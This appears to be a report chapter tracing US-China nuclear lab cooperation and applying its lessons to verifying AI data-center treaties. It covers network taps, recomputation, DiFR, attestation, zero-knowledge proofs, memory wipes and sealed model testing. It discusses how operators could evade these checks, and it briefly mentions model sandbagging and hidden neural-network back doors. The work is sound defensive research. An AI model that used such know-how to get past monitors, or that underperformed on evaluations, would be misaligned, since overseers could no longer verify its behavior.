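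The United States had already run such an exercise alone and learned that the equipment list allowed inspectors too few seismic stations and radiation detectors. It was preparing another with Russia, in which each country would write a scenario for the other to inspect. It proposed that the United States and China write a single scenario together and put both Americans and Chinese on the inspecting and inspected teams, so that participants could settle disagreements during the exercise. Within months the whole program was in trouble, and Hecker's history does not mention the exercise with China taking place.

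### The Cox Report

In 1995 an unsolicited Chinese informant gave the CIA evidence that China had detailed information about the W-88, an American submarine-launched warhead, and some information about six other American warheads. A House committee chaired by Christopher Cox, which was investigating satellite launches, extended its inquiry to the weapons laboratories in October 1998. It completed a classified report in January 1999 and published a shortened version in May. Arms Control Today's *Cox Report Overview* reprints the report's central charge, that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American thermonuclear weapons.

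In March the *New York Times* had reported a breach at Los Alamos, and two days later the government announced that the laboratory had fired a scientist, Wen Ho Lee. Prosecutors did not charge Lee with passing anything to China, but he spent nine months in solitary confinement. He then pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the government dropped the other 58.

China denied the theft and broke off all contact between its institutes and the American weapons laboratories for several years. Another dispute began in May 1999, when NATO aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and China canceled nearly all its nonproliferation talks with the United States. Those talks resumed in July 2000 but the laboratory program did not, so the espionage affair better explains why the program ended.

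### Did the exchanges cost the United States secrets?

The Cox committee argued that visits helped China identify American weapons scientists and approach them outside official meetings. *The Cox Report and the US-China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program* (Di Capua, 1999) quotes this argument at length. The committee did not claim that anyone had handed over a blueprint at a workshop, but it said that Chinese scientists had misled their hosts about their aims and that the US government had never properly weighed the risks of the exchanges against the benefits.

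Espionage certainly took place. According to Hecker, a government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah found in April 1999 that China had used spying to obtain classified warhead information, including at least the basic design of the W-88. The panel found that this information had probably sped up China's weapons work, and thought China was more likely to have used it to guide its own designs than to copy American ones.

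There is much less evidence that the exchanges were the source. The informant came forward in 1995, a year before the program's workshops began, so they cannot explain what the informant revealed, although earlier visits might. Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999), in *The Cox Committee Report*, object that Cox's committee offered no evidence for its broadest charge of theft beyond the informant's data on one weapon, and did not trace any Chinese warhead to an American source. They also quote the Jeremiah panel's statement that nobody could determine how much China owed to espionage, contacts with foreign scientists, publications or its own research. This leaves open whether the exchanges did serious damage, but it undercuts any claim to know that they did.

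Several of the program's defenders had a personal stake in it. Panofsky had started the arms control talks, and Di Capua, who insists the laboratories took firm precautions against spying from the start, worked at one of them. Still, Hecker writes that in almost thirty years nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos.

China gained from the exchanges in ways that security rules can hardly prevent. Hecker believes that Chinese scientists came mainly to learn how American laboratories worked, and that the weapons academy later rebuilt itself along American lines. Wang adds that Zhu and his colleagues used their knowledge of arms control to warn their government that a test ban was coming, and persuaded it to speed up its nuclear testing beforehand. The Americans got their only close look at a weapons complex they knew little about. But China had more to learn, because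 it had carried out about 45 nuclear tests to America's 1,054. This made the program harder to defend in Washington than the one with Russia.

### What the two countries revived

In January 2004 Hu Side, a former head of the weapons academy, told Hecker that he wanted to resume the cooperation. General Qian Shaojun, who was in charge of Chinese weapons research, first required a letter from a senior American official stating that the earlier work had been "legal and mutually beneficial". Linton Brooks, who ran the US nuclear security agency, could get the Bush administration to accept "legal" but not "beneficial". The wording mattered to Qian and Hu personally, because many Chinese, including relatives and friends of the weapons scientists, had come to believe that the country's bomb designers owed their success to theft. The Obama administration did not sign such a letter either. *U.S.-China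 Mission Rushes Bomb-Grade Nuclear Fuel Out of Africa* (Stone, 2017) quotes the Harvard nuclear expert Matthew Bunn, who called both governments "excessively stiff-necked".

The two countries resumed work with civilian institutes, under closer government control and without the name "lab-to-lab". In 2005 they held a second demonstration in Beijing. *Technical Cooperation in U.S. – China Relations* (Pregenzer, 2011) lists later projects, including better protection for radioactive sources near the venues of the 2008 Olympics and radiation detection for cargo in Shanghai and Hong Kong. Under the Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* with the China Atomic Energy Authority, the two countries established a nuclear security center in Beijing, which opened in 2016. The Department of Energy obtained an exception to American law to send the center a small amount of plutonium as a reference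 standard.

Their most demanding project was in Ghana, where a small Chinese-built research reactor ran on weapons-grade uranium. Scientists from the China Institute of Atomic Energy and Argonne National Laboratory calculated the amount of safer, low-enriched fuel needed to match the reactor's performance. They tested new fuel cores in Beijing at a facility built for the purpose, and in July 2017 a Chinese team started up the converted reactor. A month later an aircraft took the old core, which contained about one kilogram of weapons-grade uranium, back to China. Predicting a result together and then measuring it is much of what a joint verification experiment requires, though this reactor belonged to a third country and held no military secrets.

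Pregenzer, a scientist at Sandia, suggested using the Beijing center to test ways of monitoring future arms reductions, since its planned facilities closely resembled the ones Sandia used for such tests. This would have required the participation of the weapons academy, but the academy's scientists had still not taken part in the center's work by August 2017.

The academy's scientists kept meeting American academics. Hecker moved to Stanford University in 2005 and held workshops with the Chinese scientists on nuclear terrorism, tracing smuggled nuclear material and North Korea's bomb program. After 2013 China restricted its scientists' foreign travel, so most of the meetings took place in Beijing. These unofficial contacts did not reopen the official channel, which a scandal had closed. Hecker now describes military and technical cooperation between the two countries on nuclear matters as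 "essentially nonexistent".

### A Chinese method for checking warheads

In April 2025, researchers at the China Institute of Atomic Energy published a method for telling a real nuclear warhead from a fake without revealing its design. It builds on a protocol that Chinese and American scientists proposed together more than a decade earlier, according to *China unveils world's first AI nuke inspector*, a *South China Morning Post* article reprinted in *The Star*.

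Inspectors who watch a country dismantle its warheads need to know that the warheads are genuine, but radiation readings can reveal too much, as they did on the Soviet cruiser in 1989. American, British and Russian laboratories have tried to solve this with "information barriers", electronic systems that take the secret measurements and display only yes or no. The Chinese researchers object that both sides must then trust that the complicated electronics contain no back door.

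In their scheme, a polyethylene wall with 400 holes stands between the warhead and the detectors. It scrambles the neutrons enough to hide the warhead's shape but lets through a usable signal. A neural network then predicts whether the object could sustain a nuclear chain reaction. The researchers trained it on millions of simulated objects, some containing weapons-grade uranium and others lead or low-enriched uranium. Inspectors and hosts would repeat the check several times with random variations. A fake with an even chance of passing each independent round would pass ten in a row less than once in 1,000 attempts.

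The inspecting and inspected countries could write and train the software together and seal it before use. That would reduce the risk of a back door but not remove it, because hidden behavior in a neural network can be very hard to find. The newspaper adds that the researchers still have to convince China's military that the system leaks nothing, and convince other countries, especially the United States, that it works. Network taps and attesting chips in AI data centers are likely to meet the same objection.

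## What an AI experiment could measure, and how

The simplest claim a trial could test is that an agreed set of chips performed no more than a stated amount of computing, since the number of chips sets an upper limit. Amodo's three sample claims are harder to test. To confirm that the chips did only inference, the verifier must account for everything they did, because training could have taken place during any time the records don't explain. To confirm that the model in use is the one that passed certain tests, the verifier must link the tested weights to the answers customers received. To confirm that training followed the agreed code and data, the verifier must re-run parts of it. MIRI's working paper of June 2026, which sketches a system for rivals who distrust each other, argues that totals such as the number of operations are too coarse to expose hidden work. It calls for evidence that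 identifies every pass of data through a model.

### Counting chips and metering power

Inspectors can estimate the amount of computing, C, with a simple product:

C = N × R × u × t

The total number of operations is N × R × u × t, where N is the number of chips, R is the number of operations each chip can perform per second at full speed, u is the fraction of full speed it reaches, and t is the time in seconds. Suppose a hall has 1,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second. In five days, or 432,000 seconds, they can perform at most 4.3 × 10²³ operations. The actual total is lower because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If u is 0.4, it is 1.7 × 10²³. Counting the chips gives the upper limit, and a power meter helps to estimate u because busy chips draw more power.

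Counting chips needs no new technology. According to MIRI's *Summary* of its 2024 report on verification mechanisms, states could start in-person inspections almost immediately, with cameras to watch the chips between visits. States could also check a chip's rough location remotely by having it answer signals from several distant servers, since the delay in each reply limits how far away the chip can be. This works only if nobody can extract the chip's secret key and use it to answer from somewhere else, and today's chips are not secure enough to rule that out against a well-resourced attacker.

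Power use can also indicate what the chips are doing. During training, large groups of chips alternate in a regular rhythm between computing and exchanging updates, while the inference load rises and falls with customers' requests. MIRI suggests that verifiers first run sample workloads in a data center to learn which patterns go with harmless work. MIRI's working paper describes a demonstration in which two researchers, Hausenloy and Li, gave an AI model records of power, memory use, clock speed and temperature. They used it to estimate whether the chips were doing training or inference, and how large a model the chips were running.

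Such signs are hard to rely on when an operator is trying to disguise one kind of work as another. The UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that even a tamper-proof meter shows nothing about the inside of a computation. The meter's precision matters too. *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, a plan by the verification technology startup Lucid Computing, sets a target of estimating the computing done by Nvidia H100 chips from their power use to within 10 percent. That would be enough to compare a training run with a legal limit, but in a hall of 1,000 chips, a 10 percent error equals the work of 100 chips.

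Verifiers can also restrict the connections between chips to hinder training while still allowing inference. Chips that train a model together must exchange updates to its weights, whereas inference mostly sends text in and out. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 10¹² bytes. Over a link that carries 10 million bytes a second, sending one full copy takes 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours, while sending a long written answer takes a fraction of a second. Newer forms of distributed training make this restriction less effective because they exchange updates less often and compress them.

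### Network taps and recomputation

With taps and recomputation, the verifier first secures a record of everything that enters and leaves the servers and examines small parts of it later. MIRI's design works as follows:

1. An optical splitter, which is little more than two glass fibers fused together, copies the light in each cable that connects a group of servers to the outside.
2. The tap cuts the copied traffic into slices, hashes each slice and sends out only the hashes. It has no software and cannot interpret the traffic.
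3. Both sides receive the hashes. The prover recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure that the tap is sending out nothing else.
4. The prover stores the traffic and writes a manifest, an index that says what each run of hashes represents, such as the answer to a numbered request.
5. The verifier later picks hashes at random. The prover loads the matching data, the model's weights and the technical settings into a sealed cluster inside its own building.
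6. Computers in the cluster check the data against the hashes, run the computation again and compare the results. Only a short verdict leaves the room.

The cluster contains several computers of different origin, which must agree before it releases a verdict. If the prover cannot produce data that fits a hash, it fails the check. A re-run that gives a different result is more ambiguous, because the cause could be a false claim or a technical fault. If the computers disagree with each other, the cluster releases nothing and people have to investigate. A dishonest verifier could cause such disagreements on purpose, and each one would leak one bit of information, so MIRI proposes an agreed limit on how many can occur.

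If the check succeeds, the declared work explains the sampled traffic. That supports the claims about inference and about the model in use, provided the taps cover every cable and the data has no other way out. MIRI doubts that anyone can block every unofficial channel, such as faint radio signals, and aims to hold them below kilobits per second, which is far too slow to move a large model. An earlier version of the tap paper, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), does not address which workloads a rule should allow.

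The components are at different stages of development. Copying and timestamping traffic is routine, and Deutsche Börse does it with 60 devices at its Frankfurt exchange. Hashing traffic at data-center speed with fixed circuits is mostly solved in research, but MIRI knows of no commercial product. MIRI wants the whole system to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent, but nobody has measured the cost. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* notes that engineers can add taps to any existing AI data center. Cankaya co-wrote that paper and wrote MIRI's working paper, so much of the published case for this approach comes from one researcher.

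Inference is easier to monitor this way than training. A group of a few hundred chips can serve a model by itself, so the taps need to handle only the modest traffic entering and leaving the group. In a large training run, the chips constantly exchange huge amounts of data, so the verifier would have to draw the boundary around the whole cluster or tap the much faster links inside it.

To check a training run, the prover would commit to the code, the data and the weights it saved at regular intervals. The verifier would then choose one interval, start from the earlier weights and check whether the declared code and data produce the later ones. *Statistical Proof of Execution (SPEX)* (2025) credits a 2021 paper on "proof-of-learning" with the idea of recomputing individual training steps. Recomputation takes a lot of computing power for a large model, because even a short interval may have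 occupied thousands of chips. The best tests of its accuracy so far also concern inference rather than training.

### Why honest re-runs differ

Running the same model twice on the same question can give different answers, even when nobody cheats. Computers round numbers after each calculation, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then adds the other 4 and rounds to 1,000 again. If it adds 4 + 4 first and then adds 1,000, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

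AI chips add up long rows of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends partly on how many requests they are processing together. The order can slightly change the total. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a tiny difference can change which of two almost tied tokens it picks. Everything after that token may then differ. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a test in which a large model answered the same question 1,000 times, always choosing the token it rated highest, and produced 80 different answers.

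DiFR, short for "divergence from reference", measures how far a recorded answer departs from what the verifier's own copy of the model would have written. For each possible token i, the model computes a score ℓᵢ. The software adds random noise gᵢ, multiplied by a setting T called the temperature, and chooses the token with the highest total:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

The noise comes from a random-number generator with a known starting value, or seed. If the prover discloses the seed, the verifier can reproduce exactly the same noise, and only rounding differences should remain. For the token t that the prover recorded, the verifier then calculates:

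δ = max(zᵢ) − zₜ

If both sides chose the same token, δ is zero. If the verifier's top token totals 12.31 and the recorded token totals 12.30, δ is 0.01, which rounding could explain. If the recorded token totals only 7, δ is more than 5, which rounding is unlikely to explain. The verifier caps extreme values, averages δ over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold set from earlier honest runs on trusted machines.

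In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. After 300 tokens, the method could tell a model from a copy made cheaper to run by rounding its weights to four bits, with an AUC above 0.999. (AUC measures how well a test separates two groups, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) A variant that also records compressed fingerprints of the model's internal values needed only two tokens. But those fingerprints show only that the text and the internal values are consistent with each other, so they can't prove that the model chose the text.

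Checking an answer is often three to five times as fast as generating it, because the verifier already has the whole answer and can run all its tokens through the model at once. Results were weaker when the honest runs came from two different kinds of chip. For one of the two models tested, the verifier then had trouble detecting a small change in sampling temperature, because the honest results varied more.

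DiFR also has a commercial use, which should help it mature. Customers who rent a model want to know they are getting the one they paid for, and Karvonen and colleagues cite a fault at Anthropic that degraded answers for weeks before anyone noticed. They have published software that works with vLLM, a widely used program for running models.

Any tolerance for rounding differences still leaves a cheating operator a little freedom. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tries to remove that freedom by reproducing the rounding exactly. Repeated runs gave bit-identical results as long as the chip model, software, weight format, division of work among chips and number of simultaneous requests stayed the same. The exceptions were certain compressed models whose software added numbers in whatever order they arrived. Two A100 chips from different cloud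 companies also agreed exactly. Of the conditions that must match, only the number of simultaneous requests changes from moment to moment, and the operator can log it as a single integer for each pass.

Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor, and used it to reproduce a full pass through Qwen 3 4B, a small Chinese model. A verifier could therefore check the prover's work without having the same type of chip. The program is a proof of concept that has not been optimized for speed, and a trial involving Huawei chips would need a new version. The alternative is to require the operator to use software that always adds numbers in the same order. Cankaya cites a 2025 attempt at this that ran about 20 percent slower, although the Chinese company DeepSeek reports very little slowdown with its own version.

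### How many checks are enough

The sampling calculation for the hall of 1,000 chips has a general form. If a share f of the log is false and the verifier checks k entries at random, the probability of finding at least one false entry is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

With f = 1 percent and k = 300, P is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. MIRI gives these values:

| Checks | Chance of catching a 1% false share | Chance of catching a 0.1% false share |
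|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | nearly 100% | 95.0% |

The formula is optimistic because it assumes that a check always exposes a false entry. If a check succeeds only half the time, f in effect falls to 0.5 percent, and 300 checks catch the cheating about 78 percent of the time. The formula also assumes that the prover cannot predict which entries will be checked and that the log is complete.

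A small share can also be a large number of requests. In MIRI's example, 200,000 chips answer 17 billion requests a day, so 1 percent is 170 million a day.

False alarms follow the same arithmetic. If an honest entry fails the check 1 percent of the time, an audit of 300 honest entries has a 95 percent chance of producing at least one alarm, the same as if the operator had falsified 1 percent of the log. Reducing alarms to about 3 percent of honest audits requires a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 per check.

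MIRI's case for sampling rests on deterrence, since a state that wants to cheat in secret cannot risk failing even one check. This works only if a failure clearly means cheating. When hardware faults and software errors produce the same mismatch, a cheater can blame them, and an innocent operator may not be believed. The working paper therefore recommends testing to find out which false alarms are typical and what causes them. A joint trial would suit this well because the organizers could mix honest records with deliberately false ones and would know which were which.

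### Attestation by chips

An attesting chip signs a hash of the software it loads, using a secret key the manufacturer put in the chip. The verifier checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the hash with that of the agreed software. The most recent AI chips combine this with "confidential computing", which encrypts data so that even the machine's owner cannot read it during the computation.

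Attestation is cheap and fast, and it can cover both the model and the code. Harack and colleagues think it could be rolled out quickly because the feature already exists. A verifier can trust the signature only if the key has stayed secret, and cannot use it to learn about chips in the building that do not attest.

Confidential computing has a mixed security record. *Statistical Proof of Execution (SPEX)* counts four published vulnerabilities in 2024 alone in SGX, Intel's version of the technology. The UN Scientific Advisory Board does not expect confidential computing to withstand every state's capabilities. Inspection offers limited help because, as Harack and colleagues note, nobody can examine the entire structure of a leading-edge chip without destroying it. MIRI cites researchers who made a malicious change to a chip without adding any circuits, so even an electron microscope would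 hardly reveal it. MIRI's working paper recommends giving low priority to building AI chips that two rivals could both trust.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) instead proposes a separate "guarantee processor" and a secure enclosure around the AI hardware. One of its examples is counting operations across many chips, which would directly address the claim about the amount of computing. A new mechanism inside the chips would take much longer to introduce than an outside device. Harack and colleagues estimate that it would take several years for new chips to make up a meaningful part of the world's AI computing.

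### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof could replace the sealed cluster, so that none of the verifier's equipment has to handle the prover's secrets. The prover publishes a question x and an answer y, keeps the weights w secret, and proves that some w matching its earlier commitment satisfies C(x, w) = y, where C is the computation the model performs. The verifier learns that the committed model produces y from x, and nothing more about the weights.

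Producing the proof takes a great deal of extra computing. The usual benchmark is still zkLLM, a 2024 system that took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove a single pass of a model with 13 billion weights over 2,048 tokens. The pass itself needs about two operations per weight per token, or 5 × 10¹³ in all, which the same chip can do in less than a second. The proof therefore takes thousands of times as long as the pass.

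Whether this rules the method out depends on what one has to prove. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days, plus 23 days for commitments, and call current methods impractical for production. That estimate assumes a separate proof for every token. MIRI instead assumes that one proof can cover a whole request in a single pass, as DiFR's re-runs do, which cuts the proving time to 13 minutes. A single chip could then produce about 108 proofs a day.

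Since the verifier needs only a sample, 100 chips out of a fleet of 200,000 could supply roughly 11,000 proofs a day. If none failed in a day, the verifier could be 95 percent confident that no more than 0.028 percent of the claims were false. MIRI expects each proof to take ten times as much computation for a model 100 times larger, assuming the computation keeps growing with the square root of the model's size. On these figures, a trial with a small model could use zero-knowledge proofs now.

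However, the proofs work with whole numbers, while AI chips use rounded decimals, so the computation being proved is not quite the one the chips performed. MIRI regards reproducing the chips' exact rounding inside a proof as an open problem. Most proof systems also hide the model's weights but reveal its architecture, which a company may want to keep secret. Even a perfect proof shows only that the declared work is genuine, so the verifier would still need taps or another way to find undeclared work.

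### Proving that memory is empty

Anyone who trains a model in secret has to keep the changed weights somewhere until the training is finished. If the operator regularly overwrites all the memory in its machines and then reloads only files it has committed to, the secret progress is lost, but it is difficult to prove that no data survived the overwriting.

Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes filling a machine's memory with data that the machine could not have compressed or stored elsewhere. The verifier sends a short seed, from which the machine calculates a long series of values and writes one to each memory location. The verifier then asks for the contents of random locations and allows very little time for the reply. A machine that had kept other data in those locations would have to recalculate the missing values and would answer too late.

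To make this slow enough, each value depends on several earlier ones:

L(n) = H(n ‖ L(p₁) ‖ … ‖ L(pₖ))

H is the hash function, ‖ joins pieces of data end to end, and p₁ to pₖ are the earlier locations on which location n depends. The method is secure if a cheater cannot compute enough hashes before the deadline to recover a missing value. Amodo Design's test processor could compute 40.9 million hashes a second, or 40,900 within the one-millisecond deadline. The engineers therefore set the number needed to recover a value at 65,536.

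The engineers first tried the method on a Raspberry Pi, a very small computer, and wiped more than 1,900 of its roughly 2,000 megabytes of working memory, along with an attached disk. They then measured speeds on a server with an H200 chip and used them to project that wiping one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take about 43 minutes without its disks and more than 24 hours with them. Amodo Design has already corrected its first calculation, which left out part of the security requirement.

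All connected machines must wipe their memory at the same time, since otherwise data could move from one to another and back. The wiping program itself takes up some memory, which Amodo Design expects to keep below one gigabyte. Network switches also contain memory, and the engineers have not yet worked out how to wipe it. A trial could avoid the disk problem by using machines without disks or by keeping the disks outside the monitored group.

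### Testing a model in a sealed facility

The methods so far can show which model is running, but not whether it is dangerous. To find that out, one side has to test the other's model without getting a copy of it, preferably using questions the model's owner has not seen in advance.

In the simplest arrangement, the developer first commits to the model's weights. The evaluator supplies the questions, and both sides read the program that will ask the model those questions and score its answers. A sealed facility runs the program and releases only the score. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that recent chips with confidential computing can already do this in some cases. Harack and colleagues propose a more ambitious version, in which the parties would jointly build, maintain and guard a neutral data center where neither could see the other's data.

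The commitment links the tested model to the one in everyday use, because a different model's weights would not match it. MIRI's proposal includes the same comparison, so that a developer cannot substitute a weaker model during the test. Both sides also need to agree on how much the score may reveal. A whole-number percentage has 101 possible values, so it carries less than seven bits. That is tiny compared with a file of weights, but a hostile test program could hide a short secret in a series of scores. This is one reason to let the host read the program beforehand.

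Some questions have no simple score because they require judgment. Comparing hashes can show whether a model is on an approved list, but not whether a customer used it for a forbidden purpose. MIRI describes a protocol called Agentic Witnessing, in which an AI auditor reads the private files and may answer only true, false, unsure or error. This restriction limits how much private information leaks out, but it does not make the auditor's judgment reliable, particularly if someone has written the files to mislead it.

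The tests are the weakest part. MIRI observes that in 2026 AI models' abilities are growing faster than evaluators can learn to test them, and Harack and colleagues list "sandbagging", when a model performs worse than it could, among the open problems. A joint trial could avoid much of this by using a harmless test with a known result. The trial would then examine the sealed facility, so the quality of the safety test would not matter.

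### The Amodo and Lucid pilots

Two companies are turning these methods into working systems. Amodo's pilot combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Its design is close to MIRI's. The taps record what went in and out, and DiFR is used to check whether a re-run is close enough to that record. Separate teams at Amodo are working on hashing network traffic, analyzing power use and wiping memory. Amodo's account of the pilot gives no detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs.

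Lucid Computing has published more about how it will judge its system. Its testbed is two servers with eight H100 chips each, inside a government-funded research institute that runs real work on its machines. The testbed covers three claims: where the chips are, what they are doing and which model they have loaded.

A small added circuit board starts before the rest of the server, checks the built-in software and signs the power readings. The processors attest to the model and the software around it. A special network card limits and records traffic without keeping its contents. Another computer in the cluster compares these signals with a signed description of the job and issues a receipt. It links each receipt to the previous one so that nobody can remove one without detection.

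The most valuable part of the plan is the division of roles. Lucid Computing builds and repairs the system, while the institute plans the attacks without showing the company its plan in advance. Before testing starts, they agree on publication rules that require them to publish failures as well. Besides meeting the 10 percent limit on power-based estimates, the system must detect unauthorized movement of the chips and traffic above an approved level. The company must also fix every serious vulnerability the attackers find, a target that depends heavily on how hard they look.

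The project is due to take 18 months, and its plan reports no results yet. Lucid Computing itself says the testbed is not good enough for a treaty because it has only sixteen chips, nobody has worked out how to extend it to 100,000, and it can't find chips that an operator has not declared.

Of the two pilots, Lucid Computing's first system relies heavily on attestation, which MIRI does not want to depend on, while Amodo's relies on recomputation. Lucid plans to add recomputation later, so within a few years one group of attackers may be able to compare the two approaches on the same machines.

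### How close the methods are to use

Published estimates of readiness vary widely. Harack and colleagues think verifiable rules for data centers are a few years away, but that devices outside the chips, such as taps, might take only several months of focused work to design, build and install. Among experts consulted by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, the most optimistic thought mechanisms built into the hardware could reach large-scale production with two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought this was impossible.

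The disagreement is partly about what counts as success. MIRI assumes the prover is a government working with all its companies and the best hackers in the world. Few systems of any kind would pass that test. Because individual methods are weak, Baker and colleagues combine six largely independent layers, including chip features, taps, sensors and information from staff. They intend each layer to be able to verify compliance by itself, so a cheater would have to defeat all of them. Lucid's plan takes a similar view on a smaller scale.

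Specialists have begun to agree on what to build first. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya reports that about 40 people at a workshop in Berkeley largely settled on a basic design in which the prover declares its workloads and the verifier checks them with added devices and a cluster that lets very little information out. They also concluded that small demonstrations with ordinary commercial parts could closely resemble the equipment a treaty would need. The field is still tiny, and Cankaya describes it as short of money and skilled people.

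Lucid Computing cites a progress report by Amodo that finds significant advances in verification algorithms but grades four practical tasks as "not on track": securing the recomputation servers, reporting results, making sure taps are properly installed, and physical security. Independent attacks on recomputation systems had not started. The published accuracy figures for DiFR therefore measure how well it detects altered models and settings in a laboratory, and are weak evidence of how a complete system would perform against a skilled team trying to deceive it.

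## Which methods each side could accept

The verifier wants authentication, the assurance that a verification instrument gives true readings. The party under inspection, which arms control specialists call the host, wants certification, the assurance that the instrument leaks no secrets. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) note in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* that providing either one alone is fairly easy, but providing both is harder. Each side wants to be the last to examine the instrument in private, and whoever has it last could tamper with it.

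### How nuclear inspectors handled it

Under New START, inspectors who brought their own radiation detectors had to send them 30 days ahead. The host could spend eight hours partly taking them apart while an inspector watched, and it stored them between visits. This protected the host's secrets well but gave the inspectors little assurance that nobody had altered the equipment.

MacArthur and colleagues, who worked at the Los Alamos laboratory, propose a procedure that gives both sides more:

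1. The two sides design the instrument together and build several identical copies.
2. The host examines every copy and certifies it.
3. The inspectors pick one copy at random to use and at least one more to take home.
4. At home they take that copy apart to see whether it matches the agreed design.
5. Both sides test the copy they will use, inside the host's facility, and then make the measurement.

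Suppose there are ten copies and the host has rigged five. The trick works only if the inspectors use a rigged copy and take home a sound one. The chance of that is 5/10 × 5/9, or about 28 percent. Rigging more or fewer copies lowers that chance. If the inspectors take two copies home, the host's best chance falls to about 18 percent.

The inspectors need to take a copy apart because ordinary testing can miss a "hidden switch", a feature that makes the equipment work correctly in tests but give false readings in use. Tolk, an engineer at Sandia, uses this term in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* (2007) and also recommends buying parts anonymously so that an adversary can't alter them first. Neither side should be able to add a "black box", a component that the other doesn't fully understand.

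The instrument should also act as an information barrier by comparing its measurement with an agreed threshold, such as a minimum amount of plutonium, and displaying only yes or no. Tolk points out that even then, the time needed to count radiation can leak information, because a short count means the source must be strong.

Britain and Norway tried a version of this bargain in a 2010 exercise, described in a UK government presentation (2012). The host supplied and operated the equipment to protect security, and in return agreed to random selection and a confirmatory inspection. MacArthur and colleagues warn that nobody had yet fully tried joint development and that the practical side of random selection was poorly understood.

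Baker (2023) concludes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of AI verification would be no worse than those arms controllers have already managed. In a later survey, Baker and colleagues apply procedures from nuclear verification to devices such as network taps. Both countries would use the same simple, published design, and the host would scan the devices and take apart a random sample.

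This works well for a device as simple as an optical splitter but badly for an AI chip, because nobody can fully compare a chip with its design. Known test jobs are easy to run on a computer, but MacArthur and colleagues could not see how inspectors would put a known test source into a warhead detector without the host knowing which source it was.

### Why access is dangerous for the host

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the conflict between assurance and secrecy has prevented most arms control agreements. They reason that fear of cheating can't be the whole explanation, because a state could dispel it by letting its rival inspect. States refuse because inspections would also reveal other things, such as the weak points of a military base. A workable agreement therefore needs enough transparency to expose cheating but not so much that the inspecting side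 gains a large military advantage, and sometimes no level of access meets both conditions.

Their model makes the first condition exact. If we leave out the discount they apply to future gains, an agreement without inspections can hold when:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

- λ is the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds in a given period, after which everyone knows about it.
- τ is the chance that the rival detects an effort that has not yet succeeded.
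- S is what the two sides together save by avoiding an arms race or war, and so the most the rival can offer as a reward for compliance.
- G is how much better off the cheat is after arming than after getting caught.
- k is the cost of the effort.

If λ is 0.1, S is 2, G is 10 and k is 0.2, the right side is 0.8. If satellites and spies detect a tenth of secret efforts, the left side is 0.38, so a government does better by cheating. Inspections that raise τ to 0.5 bring the left side to 1.1, which is enough if the inspectors learn nothing else. If they also learn how to defeat the host, their government may do better by breaking the agreement and using that knowledge.

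Coe and Vaynman find this problem in several periods. In their account, Iraq obstructed inspections after the Gulf War because it expected the United States to use the access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, the most successful agreement covered only large warships, which governments could count through ordinary espionage.

Van der Vink and Paine's history of the 1988 experiment puts more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman answer such accounts by arguing that domestic opponents are powerful only because no inspection the host could tolerate would satisfy them. In a later book, Vaynman gives domestic politics a larger role, arguing that a change of leader or social unrest can create uncertainty that makes rivals more willing to agree.

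A trial avoids part of the problem, since it doesn't have to catch every cheat and the host can choose a room with little worth stealing.

### Daley's feedback loop

Daley applies this argument to an imagined agreement under which the United States and China must announce any AI training run above a certain size. Even summary data would be revealing, because regular totals could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a record of breakdowns could show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could combine these figures with satellite pictures, job advertisements and scientific papers, and could analyze them again years later with better AI.

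Daley expects these problems to reinforce each other, so a better monitoring system can make agreement harder. A host that fears such analysis hands over less data, which leaves the verifier less certain. Better software restores some of that certainty but also extracts more secrets, so the host becomes more cautious still. Domestic opponents then use the remaining doubt to demand stricter checks.

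How much doubt to accept is a political choice. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban and the United States wanted seven, but neither side derived its number from seismology.

Daley's remedy is filterability, which means the host can check for itself that compliance evidence is separated from secrets. He wants a technical body to state in advance which kinds of attacker it is guarding against, then test how much information leaks when a verifier asks many questions or combines the answers with other data. Recent research has measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley calls it conjecture that anyone could do the same for large AI clusters against a hostile state.

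A joint trial could produce some of the missing evidence. But a visitor who learned a secret would have good reason not to say so, so the host would need its own analysts to study everything the instruments released and see what they could infer.

### Attestation and the H20 dispute

Attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about its own state, is the hardest method for the two countries to share. To rely on an Nvidia chip's signature, China would have to trust a key that an American company installed, and the United States would have the same problem with Huawei chips.

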